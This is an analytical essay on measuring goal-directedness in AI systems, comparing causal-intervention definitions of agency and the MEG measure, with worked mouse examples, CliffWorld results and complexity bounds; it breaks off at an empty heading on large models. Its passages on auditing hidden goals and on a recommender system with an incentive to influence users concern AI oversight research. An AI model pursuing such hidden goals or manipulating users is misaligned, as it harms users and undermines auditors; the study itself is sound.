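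The distinction is easier to see if the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. Lifting the mouse onto the right-hand square in a single round is an intervention on an object-level variable, and the mouse cannot adapt to it. Changing p for all rounds is an intervention on a mechanism. To find out how the decision rule responds, the experimenter waits until the mouse has stopped learning and then watches it over many rounds (strictly, infinitely many).

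### Finding out what responds to what

The next step is to draw a causal graph of all six variables, with an arrow from W to V if changing W alone can change V. For each pair, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Set every variable other than W and V to some fixed value.
2. Set W to one value and then to another, and compare the resulting distributions of V.
3. If the distributions differ, draw the arrow and go on to the next pair.
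4. If they do not differ, try other values of W and of the fixed variables until none are left.

With q fixed at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 switches the mouse's decision rule from "right" to "left", so there is an arrow from p to the decision rule. With p fixed at 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 also switches the rule from "right" to "left", so there is an arrow from q as well. There are no arrows from the decision rule to p or q, since the ice is equally slippery whatever rule the mouse follows.

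Much work on causality assumes that mechanisms do not respond to one another. The physical law that relates altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Kenton and colleagues look for agents where this assumption fails.

### Separating ends from means

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, although the mouse cares about the ice only because it affects getting the cheese. To detect this difference, the experimenter cuts links in the graph. For example, to cut the link from the mouse's choice to its position, the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse always ends up on the right, whatever it chooses, and lets the mouse learn this.

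An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects any other object-level variable.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when V no longer affects any other object-level variable.

The arrow from q to the decision rule is terminal. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so it has no outgoing link to cut, and once the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to q. The arrow from p is not terminal, because the mouse stops responding to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

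A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. The mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure is correct under five assumptions. Among other things, every agent must maximise expected utility in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way. Each set of connected decisions and utilities must belong to a single agent. If a human and a robot assistant share one utility, the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent.

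Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also report some that do not exist. If a system does not adapt to a change under these conditions, it may have no goal, but the modeller may also have left out the variable its goal concerns, or the system may have had no way to detect the change.

### Counting the experiments

Suppose each of the six variables has two possible values. For each variable, the experimenter needs its distribution under all 2^5 = 32 settings of the other five, so the whole graph takes up to 6 × 32 = 192 interventional distributions. For n variables the number is n × 2^(n−1), which is about 10 million for 20 variables and about 2 × 10^13 for 40.

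These figures are upper limits, because the search for an arrow stops as soon as one comparison reveals it. If the arrow is absent, the search has to make every comparison. In a graph of 40 variables, that means one comparison for each of the 2^38 settings of the other 38 variables, or about 270 billion for a single arrow. Showing that a system adapts to no change can therefore take far more experiments than showing that it adapts to some change.

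In another respect the figures are too low, because real mechanisms have more than two values. The slip parameter can be any number from 0 to 1. Even the correctness proof, which needs only deterministic mechanisms, requires four for the mouse's position. The position can match the choice, reverse it, always be left, or always be right. Giving the position and cheese mechanisms four values each raises the total from 192 to 640. A variable with five binary causes has 2^32 possible deterministic mechanisms, or about four billion.

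The procedure also assumes that the experimenter knows each distribution exactly. With finite samples, two identical distributions sometimes look different. In the six-variable graph, checking for an arrow that does not exist takes 16 comparisons, and a single false alarm makes the procedure draw the arrow. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 56 per cent. A stricter test reduces this risk but needs more data for every distribution.

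### When the system has to learn again

Most of these distributions do not require the mouse to learn anything. To find out how its position depends on its choice, the experimenter sets the decision rule directly, along with everything else. The mouse needs to learn only when the experimenter wants to see how the decision rule itself responds. Object-level variables do not influence mechanisms in these models, so that response depends only on the settings of the other mechanisms. Since half of the variables are mechanisms, there are far fewer settings that require learning, again with two values per variable.

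| Variables | Interventional distributions | Mechanism settings, any mechanism may adapt | Mechanism settings, one decision rule adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 192 | 12 | 4 |
| 20 | about 10 million | 5,120 | 512 |
| 40 | about 2 × 10^13 | about 10 million | 524,288 |

The last column applies if the experimenter already knows that everything except one decision rule is fixed, for example because the rest is the code of a simulator. If the decision rule is a neural network that learns only in training, each of these settings can require a new training run. A laboratory could train a small network 512 times, but hardly a large language model. Two training runs in the same environment can also produce different policies by chance, so each setting may need several runs. (The correctness proof avoids this problem in part by assuming that agents always break ties between equally good rules in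 the same way.)

Retraining is necessary because Kenton and colleagues usually count the training process, rather than the frozen policy, as the agent. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, though they admit that having to consider this process may seem inconvenient.

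This result is awkward for someone who wants to assess a finished network. If the network cannot adapt, no experiment on it is necessary. The resource-intensive experiments test the training process, which may have been optimising for something that the network pursues badly or not at all.

### Telling the system about the change

Kenton and colleagues note that people would usually adapt without retraining if an experimenter told them in ordinary language that their actions now have different consequences. A language model told in its prompt that the ice now carries it the wrong way may also choose differently, although its weights are the same. The paper does not classify such a model, and its definitions seem to allow two classifications.

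One can treat the message as an object-level variable that the model observes before it chooses. The model's decision rule is then a fixed function from messages to choices, and since this function never changes, the model is not an agent. Alternatively, one can treat the message as the experimenter's way of telling the model that a mechanism has changed, as one would tell a person. The decision rule is then whatever the model does after reading the message, and this rule adapts.

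The second answer seems fairer, because one could also describe a person as a fixed function from everything they hear to everything they do. However, a lookup table would then count as an agent if it listed the right move for each of four messages about the ice and the cheese. The definition would therefore do much less to exclude systems that respond without learning anything.

A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' online summary raised a related problem. Agents that can reflect, including people, can change their policy in response to a single event. In a causal graph, this appears as an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. The algorithm stops with an error if it finds such an arrow.

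If prompts count as interventions, they take far less compute than training runs. The 512 settings in the table would need 512 prompts, each repeated enough times to estimate the model's choices. But this would measure how the model responds to a description of a change. The model might treat the description as false, or respond as the experimenter seems to expect. It might also fail to detect the same change when no prompt describes it. An experimenter would still have to actually change some environments to check whether the model responds the same way.

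### Randomising many variables at once

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that fixing all variables but one may not be the most efficient procedure, and point to faster methods from research on causal discovery. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, a conference paper from 2005, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) proved that log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough to find all arrows among N variables, and that this many are necessary in the worst case. That is 5 experiments for 20 variables and 6 for 40. If each experiment may randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough.

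Each experiment can test many pairs at once, which reduces the number of experiments needed. An experiment can reveal an arrow from W to V if it randomises W but not V. In one scheme, each variable gets a different binary number, and the k-th experiment randomises all variables with a 1 in the k-th digit. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair some experiment randomises one variable and not the other. Every pair also needs an experiment that randomises neither variable, or one that randomises only the other variable. A good choice of numbers ensures this too, except when N is a power of two, which requires one more experiment without any intervention.

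Comparing these 5 experiments with 10 million distributions exaggerates the saving, because one experiment in Eberhardt and colleagues' sense covers all combinations of values of the randomised variables. Counted this way, the procedure that fixes all variables but one takes 20 experiments, one for each variable left free. Most of the 10 million distributions are combinations of values within those experiments, and randomising samples these combinations instead of trying them all.

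Eberhardt and colleagues describe their bounds as "combinatorial rather than statistical", meaning that the bounds leave out how much data each experiment needs. This omission is serious for mechanisms of a trained system, because each data point requires setting the mechanisms and then completing a full training run. A single experiment could therefore consist of hundreds of training runs.

The result also requires that there are no hidden common causes, no bias in which cases enter the sample and no feedback cycles. The data must show exactly the statistical independences that the graph implies, so no influence can mask another.

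The mouse on ice can violate this last assumption. Suppose that an experimenter tosses a fair coin to set p to 0.75 or 0.25, and another to set q to 0.9 or 0.1, and repeats this with many mice. When p is 0.75, the mice learn to go right if q is 0.9, which is half of the time. When p is 0.25, they learn to go right if q is 0.1, which is also half of the time. The decision rule is therefore statistically independent of p although p influences it, and the same is true of q. A method that reads independence as the absence of an arrow would miss both arrows and conclude that the mouse is not an agent. Fixing q while changing p reveals the influence at once. (Unequal odds for the two coins would also reveal it, though less clearly.)

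### Mechanisms that influence each other

In Kenton and colleagues' models, the mechanisms can form cycles, although the object-level variables never do. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best decision rule depends on the other's, so the model has arrows in both directions between the two rules. Eberhardt and colleagues state that their results do not extend to such feedback.

Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models*, worked out how many experiments it takes to identify a causal graph with cycles. Let c be the size of the largest group of variables in which each one influences every other, directly or indirectly. In the worst case, identifying the graph takes at least c experiments, at least one of which must intervene on c − 1 or more variables at once. Intervening on each variable separately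 is always enough for a graph without cycles, but it can fail for a graph with them.

The worst case is a group in which every variable directly influences every other, with the possible exception of one arrow from X to Y. If the experimenter leaves a third variable Z free, X influences Y through Z even if the arrow is missing. Controlling for Z statistically does not help, because Y also influences Z. The experimenter can tell whether the arrow exists only by intervening on every variable in the group except Y.

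Kenton and colleagues started with this design. If all mechanisms form one such group, the method needs at least one experiment per mechanism, so the logarithmic saving disappears. Mokhtarian and colleagues give a general method that exceeds the lower bound by only a logarithmic term. It assumes no hidden common causes, that the independences in the data match the graph, and that the model's equations always have a unique solution. Kenton and colleagues also assume a unique solution, which rules out competitions with several stable outcomes.

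Stronger assumptions allow simpler experiments. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2025) considers cyclic systems in which all influences are linear and at most one source of noise is Gaussian. Under these assumptions, observation alone narrows the graph to a set of candidates. Each intervention on a single variable then reveals all of that variable's direct causes, and the experimenter chooses the next intervention by estimating which one will eliminate the most candidates. In simulations, a small number of interventions recovered the true graph.

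Decision rules rarely fit this description. The mouse's choice jumps from one side to the other when p crosses one half, in a direction that depends on q, and no linear equation behaves like this. The savings are therefore more reliable for object-level variables, where experiments were already relatively easy to run, than for the mechanisms of systems that adapt to one another, where each data point may require a training run.

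### Which variables count as mechanisms

Someone has to decide which variables are mechanisms before any experiment. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it. One can describe the position of the cheese as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as the mechanism that determines which move leads to the cheese. The causal relations are essentially the same in both descriptions, but the algorithm finds an agent only if the model contains mechanism variables.

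The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues show. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. Removing only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing only correctness makes it the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and utilities exist only relative to a choice of variables. This is defensible, since one can reasonably say in each case that somebody chose something for a purpose, but it means two careful modellers can report different agents in the same system.

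MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the definition for giving only a yes-or-no answer, and they call the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. This fits Kenton and colleagues' paper, which works through examples by reasoning about what the experiments would show. In one example, a system recommends content to people and earns utility from the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than from real clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system has no incentive to influence people's opinions.

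Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if people reacted differently to recommendations. If the developers trained the predictor on past behaviour, it would predict different clicks, and the system would learn a different policy. The policy therefore responds to how recommendations change people. This conclusion required knowing how the developers obtained the predictor, but no experiments. The definition can thus be useful with almost no computation when a system's construction is well understood, but an unfamiliar system requires experiments because nobody can yet work out the answers by reasoning.

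There are also mechanisms that nobody can change. The commenter on the online summary argued that if a modeller can neither intervene on a mechanism nor observe it apart from the variable it governs, the mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination. More computing power would not help, because the modeller would still be unable to intervene.

MacDermott and colleagues still see an advantage in interventions. A goal that predicts a system's behaviour in familiar conditions may differ from the goal the system actually pursues, and changing the conditions could reveal the difference. Their own measure, MEG, does not reliably distinguish the two. They suggest that applying it to behaviour under interventions might correct this, but they leave that to future work.

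## Measures computed by solving a known environment

Applying Kenton and colleagues' definition requires changing the environment and checking whether the system adapts. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) keeps the environment fixed and measures how much better a goal predicts the system's actions than random choice does. Making this prediction requires working out how a system with that goal would act, which means solving the environment, usually many times. A laptop can do this for a grid of forty cells. Known results on planning suggest that the computation soon becomes infeasible for larger environments and for partially observed ones.

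### The most random policy that does equally well

A goal alone is not enough to predict a system's actions, because two systems with the same goal may differ in how well they pursue it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. Given a utility function U, they take the most random policy that attains each achievable expected utility. They measure randomness by entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. This follows a principle from the physicist Edwin Jaynes that a prediction should assume nothing beyond the stated constraint, which here is the level of expected utility.

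MEG is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The maximum is over all maximum entropy policies π′ for U. The sum is over the system's decisions, where a is the action it takes, s is what it observes beforehand and n is the number of available actions. The expectation is over what happens when the system follows its own policy π. Logarithms are natural, so the measure is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

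The mouse that goes towards the cheese four times in five has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, if the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision, a maximum entropy policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the move). The rationality parameter β is zero for random movement and infinite for perfect play. The move towards the cheese has a probability of e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. This policy is identical to the mouse's own, so no other policy predicts the mouse better. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and that of a random guess is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

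A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always goes left scores 0, because it moves towards the cheese half of the time and no policy in the set predicts its moves better than a coin toss. MEG therefore ranks the three mice in the expected order. The score also measures evidence. Each round with the four-in-five mouse multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-directed prediction by about 1.2 on average, and twenty rounds multiply them by about 47.

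### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it does not change MEG. If β were fixed at 1, as is common in related work on inferring rewards, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the doubled utility function describes the same goal. Maximising over all levels of competence avoids this problem, because β halves when the utilities double.

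The number may also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. For anyone who finds this odd, the paper suggests giving a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random.

MEG ranges from zero to the sum of log n over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy reaches the upper limit. The limit grows with the number of decisions, so a score of 5 may exceed the limit in one environment and be a small fraction of it in another. Comparing scores between environments requires a correction that the definition does not include, such as dividing by the limit.

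A system has zero MEG towards anything it cannot affect. If no action changes the expected utility, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy. The same argument rules out indifference as a goal, much as the rule for ties does in Orseau and colleagues' definition.

### When nobody knows the goal

MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for a class of utility functions as the highest MEG of any function in the class. This definition is for cases where the possible goal is not known in advance, such as when someone suspects that a recommender system is influencing its users but does not know in which direction. The class can contain all utility functions of some chosen target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The targets may include variables the system does not influence. For a system that follows instructions, they should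 include the instruction, because otherwise no single utility function can fit a system that fetches cheese on one request and water on another.

One theorem shows that if a system's actions affect a distant outcome T only through some intermediate variables S, then the system's MEG towards S is at least as high as its MEG towards T. The proof converts a utility function over T into one over S by assigning each value of S the expected utility of the T that follows from it. Both functions rank all policies the same way. An observer therefore doesn't have to look as far ahead as the system's goal, because a system that pursues a goal for next week shows at least as much goal-directedness towards the state of the world tomorrow.

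This can greatly shorten the calculation, but S has to include everything through which today's decisions affect the future. For a mouse on a grid, that is just its position, but for a company it includes every relevant contract, debt and promise, and the class of utility functions over all of these is enormous.

### Solving for the score

The algorithms in the paper apply to MDPs. For a given β, they find the maximum entropy policy by soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision. The soft value of the last action is its expected utility. For earlier steps the value is

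Q(s, a) = E[ U + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′)) ],

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β Q).

Ordinary planning uses the largest Q(s′, a′) instead of the logarithm. The soft version adds a bonus for having several good options. At β = 1, two actions worth 1 each give a soft value of 1.69, while actions worth 1 and 0 give 1.31. As β grows, the bonus shrinks to zero and the method approaches ordinary planning.

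The last step is to find the best β. The derivative of the predictive accuracy with respect to β equals the system's expected utility minus that of the predicted policy, so the algorithm raises β when the system does better than predicted and lowers it when the system does worse. For the four-in-five mouse, if β starts at 0 and the algorithm adds the full difference at each step, β takes the values 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68 as it approaches 0.69. The accuracy has a single peak as a function of β, so the search cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum. For a perfect policy the best β is infinite and the algorithm never reaches it, but the score still converges.

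A second algorithm also learns the utility function, represented by a neural network. At each step it solves the environment for the current utility function and β, compares the predicted behaviour with the real behaviour, and adjusts the utility function and β. It can stop at a local optimum, so its result is only a lower bound on the MEG for the class.

A set of complete recorded trajectories can replace the policy, since averaging over them estimates the expectation in the formula. The algorithms still need the environment to calculate how unrecorded policies would perform.

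### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one cell further up than its action would. The goal square gives a reward of 10, the cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1. They used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to learn utility functions.

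One experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier step by step, by extending the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG, true reward | MEG, learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

With four possible moves, each decision can add at most 1.39 to the score, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 decisions. The MEG for the true reward falls as the goal gets larger, except for a slight rise at four squares. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall to more policies doing well when the goal is larger, which makes doing well weaker evidence of a goal. The scores for the learned utility function stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of only those squares predicts the agent's path better than the true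 goal does. The goal that scores highest is therefore narrower than the one for which the policy was optimal.

In the first row, the score for the learned utility function is too low. It should be the maximum over a class that includes the true reward, since a network with 256 hidden units can assign any values to forty cells. The maximum must therefore be at least 37.8, the true reward's score, but the algorithm found only 34.3 on average. It missed at least 3.5 nats, or 9 per cent, in an environment that a laptop can solve completely. The search may have missed as much or more in the other rows, but the table doesn't contain enough information to tell.

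Each run of the search gives a lower bound on the true score, as long as the computer solves the environment exactly. A high score is therefore sound evidence that some goal in the class predicts the behaviour well, but a low score may only mean that the search failed. This makes it harder for an auditor to show that a system has no goals of a certain kind. Starting the search from every goal the auditor already suspects would at least ensure that the result is no lower than the scores of those goals. Reporting the best run instead of the average would also help, because the highest lower bound is the closest to the true score.

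The other experiment varied the quality of the policy. With probability ε the agent moved at random, and otherwise it took the best move.

| ε | MEG, true reward | MEG, learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

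Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes random, as MacDermott and colleagues expected, but the fall is surprisingly large. If the two experiments used the same settings, making one move in ten at random reduces the MEG for the true reward from 37.8 to 2.4, although the agent still takes the best move at least nine times in ten.

The probable cause is that maximum entropy policies make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more utility. An agent that errs at a fixed rate is as likely to step off a cliff as to waste a step on open ground, and no value of β fits both errors. A learned utility function can compensate by making the cliff less bad, so it predicts the agent's actions far better. Orseau and colleagues' agent model has a fixed error rate and would fit such an agent without difficulty. The measured goal-directedness of an error-prone agent therefore depends on whether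 the measure assumes the kind of errors the agent makes.

### From forty cells to a language model

Each change to β or the utility function requires solving the environment again. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the number of operations in one backward step as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With forty cells and four moves, each step takes 6,400 operations.

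For a language model, the state includes the text so far, and no computer can store a value for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the soft values by sampling or similar methods, which makes the lower bound only approximate. In practice this would probably mean using reinforcement learning to train a second network to act as a system with the hypothesised goal would, and training it further whenever β or the utility function changes. If the second network plans badly, it predicts poorly, and the measure underestimates how goal-directed the system under study is.

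If the goal were about the text itself, the observer would not need to model anything outside it, but the triviality problem would return. A program that prints the letter "a" a thousand times would score the maximum of about 11,500 nats. The goal has to be an effect of the text, such as a program passing its tests or a customer buying a product, and the observer then needs an environment in which different texts can have different effects. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accordingly used small grids to compare a language model agent with optimal policies.

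The score also depends on where the system spends its time. Two policies that differ only in the first state can receive very different scores if that difference leads one to a region where their shared behaviour serves the goal and the other to a region where it does not. Running the system in more environments shows more of its behaviour, but requires solving each added environment.

### How hard planning is

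Complexity theory helps distinguish difficulties that faster computers might overcome from those they probably will not. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the time needed to find an optimal policy in an MDP grows only as a fixed power of the number of states and actions. It also proves that the problem is "P-complete", meaning that it is among the hardest problems with this property, so dividing the work among many processors is unlikely to speed it up dramatically. If the effect of every action is certain, parallel computers can solve the problem very fast.

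A running time polynomial in the number of states is useful only if the states can be listed, and a world described by a hundred yes-or-no features has too many to list. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* reports that planning is EXPTIME-complete for environments that have random effects and this kind of compact description. It is proven, not just widely believed, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an EXPTIME-complete problem.

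Hidden states make planning harder, even when there are few of them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning in POMDPs over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. These problems include all puzzles whose solutions are quick to check. If the mouse can neither see nor smell anything, planning is somewhat easier (NP-complete), because a plan is then a single list of moves.

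This difficulty also arises when MEG is applied to POMDPs, which the definition allows but the published algorithms do not cover. Suppose a mouse can choose among three doors. The first gives a certain payoff of K, the second leads into a POMDP, and the third gives a terrible payoff, which ensures that taking the first door is not the only worst policy. Taking the first door then reaches the highest possible MEG exactly when it is the only best policy, which is when no policy in the POMDP earns K or more. A program that computed MEG exactly for every POMDP could therefore determine whether a POMDP has a policy worth at least K, which is the PSPACE-complete problem.

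Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that it is most likely impossible to build, for every POMDP, a system that acts optimally and chooses each action quickly, even with unlimited preparation. Real systems therefore fall short of the best policy in hard environments because they lack computing power, and their errors may be systematic, for example because they plan only three moves ahead. MEG doesn't model limited foresight. It treats these departures from perfect planning as randomness, so such a system scores lower than it would under a more accurate model of its planning.

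A fast general method is unlikely even if the system is compared only with policies that have limited memory. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that finding the best randomized controller with a fixed number of memory states is still NP-hard.

With no limit on the number of steps, a program can approximate the value of a POMDP to any precision if later rewards count for less, because rewards far in the future hardly matter. If the goal is instead to reach the cheese eventually, no program can do this for every POMDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recounts the known result that even a rough approximation is impossible, because no algorithm can always tell a POMDP where the best chance of success is above two thirds from one where it is below one third.

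Their own theorem is more encouraging, since it shows that a program can approximate the best chance of success in every POMDP where the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once a system in such an environment knows the current state, it will know every later state too. The mouse that navigates by smell is in an environment of this kind, because the effects of its moves are certain and the cheese stays put. An icy floor would qualify only if the mouse's observations always revealed whether it had slipped. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm finishes, but not that it finishes soon.

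### Machines that solve a POMDP exactly

In Biehl and Virgo's approach, an observer starts with a machine, a proposed POMDP and a map from the machine's internal states to beliefs. The observer has to check that the beliefs follow Bayes' rule and that the machine's outputs are optimal when later rewards are discounted. Biehl and Virgo write that this check is possible "in principle".

Checking the beliefs of a machine with finitely many states is easy because there are finitely many equations. Checking the condition on actions is much harder. For example, suppose the mouse can enter a maze blind, and each move in the maze has random effects. At any time the mouse may ring a bell, which gives a reward of 1 if it is at the cheese and −1 if it is not. Staying outside gives a reward of 0. A machine with a single internal state that always stays outside is optimal exactly when no sequence of moves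 ends at the cheese with a probability above one half. Discounting makes the payoff smaller but cannot change its sign. A classical theorem about probabilistic automata shows that no program can decide for every such maze whether a good enough sequence exists. Therefore no program can carry out Biehl and Virgo's check in every case, even for machines with one state.

In many cases, a program can determine whether the machine's choice is best by approximating the values of the actions. A good enough approximation settles the question if every other action is worse by some margin or if another action is better. The program can run forever only if there is an exact tie, and ties also contributed to the uncomputability of AIXI.

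Requiring exact beliefs excludes most real machines. Suppose that the cheese lies to the left or right of the mouse, and a smell indicates the correct side three times in four. Each smell from the left then triples the odds that the cheese is there. Starting from even odds, the mouse can reach 3 to 1, 9 to 1, 27 to 1 and so on without limit, but a machine with finitely many states cannot represent all of these. A machine that rounds the odds fails the test, since Biehl and Virgo leave approximate updating for other work. In their worked example, the machine's internal state can be any real number between 0 and 1. They interpret this number as the probability of one of two hidden states, and the machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is above.

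A later paper in the same line of research, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only a system's outward behaviour, which removes the need to know its internal states.

### A second mouse

The measures above concern a single system. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that the approach fails when several systems interact. In their example, two mice look for the same cheese. Neither knows where it is, but both can smell it, and each observes the other's decision even though they decide at the same time. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from each decision to the other. The joint probabilities in a graph with such a cycle no longer split into one factor per variable, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the problem is computationally intractable.

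The example does not support that conclusion. If the mice decide at the same time, neither can see the other's decision before making its own. If each sees the other's previous move, all arrows point forward in time and the cycle disappears. A cycle also does not in itself require much computation, since two mice with two moves each have only four joint outcomes.

In the competitive version, the best policy for each mouse depends on the other's policy. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods for finding an equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best replies to each other, take time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. However, measuring the MEG of one mouse does not require an equilibrium, because the other mouse already has a policy, and an observer can treat it as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld.

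This also handles a case that Rajcic and Søgaard consider especially hard, in which one mouse walks away from the cheese and the other cannot tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. If the second mouse tends to fall for the bluff, planning against its actual policy shows that walking away helps the first mouse get the cheese, so that goal predicts the bluff. If the first mouse has misjudged its rival, it will look less goal-directed than it is. A more faithful model would then have to include what each mouse thinks the other thinks, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the computation this requires grows quickly with each level of belief.

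If the rival is treated as part of the environment, the state must include whatever the rival remembers, and the observer must be able to run other policies against the rival. Running those policies takes only computing time when the rival is a simulated mouse, but may be impossible when it is a human negotiator, however much computing time is available.

Their conclusion is easier to support if we measure how far the two mice together serve a common goal. The definition of MEG allows any set of variables as the decisions, so both mice's moves can go into a single set. Predicting those moves requires finding the best pair of policies for two mice that smell different things and cannot share what they know. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that this kind of planning is NEXP-complete, even for two agents, which makes it intractable without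 relying on any unproven assumption. Adding a second mouse can therefore lead to intractability, but the cause is the mice's separate information and shared goal, not a cycle in the graph.

### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard infer from these and other difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Intractability does not establish this, because a quantity can be objective even when it is intractable to compute. For example, finding the shortest tour through a thousand cities is intractable in general, but the length of that tour does not depend on who computes it.

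Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument about the choice of model. MEG depends on which variables the observer considers, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to observe it. This is true, but speed also depends on a frame of reference. Two observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the class of utility functions will agree on the MEG. But they have no rule for choosing these inputs, and more computing power would not provide one.

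Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants a particular piece of cheese, or wants it before a certain time. In CliffWorld, the narrower goal predicts behaviour more accurately, so it has the higher MEG. If two goals predict behaviour equally well, their MEG is the same and cannot be used to tell which one the system has. A test with different cheese or a later deadline could distinguish them, so the ambiguity often reflects missing observations rather than a fact that depends on the observer.

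Some of their other cases are less troubling. They argue that the definition is too permissive because every policy is equally good at getting cheese in a grid without cheese, which makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence. But every policy in that grid scores zero, on a scale that runs to 0.69, and zero means no evidence of a goal. Their objection holds only in that the measure gives the same score to a mouse that does not care about cheese and a mouse that wants it but cannot act on that wish.

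Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that networks do not encode goals directly, though they allow that the choice of classifier may be to blame. The choice of classifier seems the likelier explanation for this experiment. A network's weights determine everything it does, but many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so raw weights are a poor input for a simple classifier. Running each network on a few test points would probably have identified its task.

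Rajcic and Søgaard propose simulating several agents in realistic surroundings and observing features such as persistence under changing constraints, instead of computing a score. They mainly ask that researchers state the assumptions behind existing measures and limit them to suitable settings, and do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided. Simulation avoids the planning computation needed to work out what an ideal agent would do. It still needs an environment in which agents can act, and that environment has to resemble the one where people will use them. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the environment to match keeps changing as people change how they use such agents.

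## What has been measured in large models

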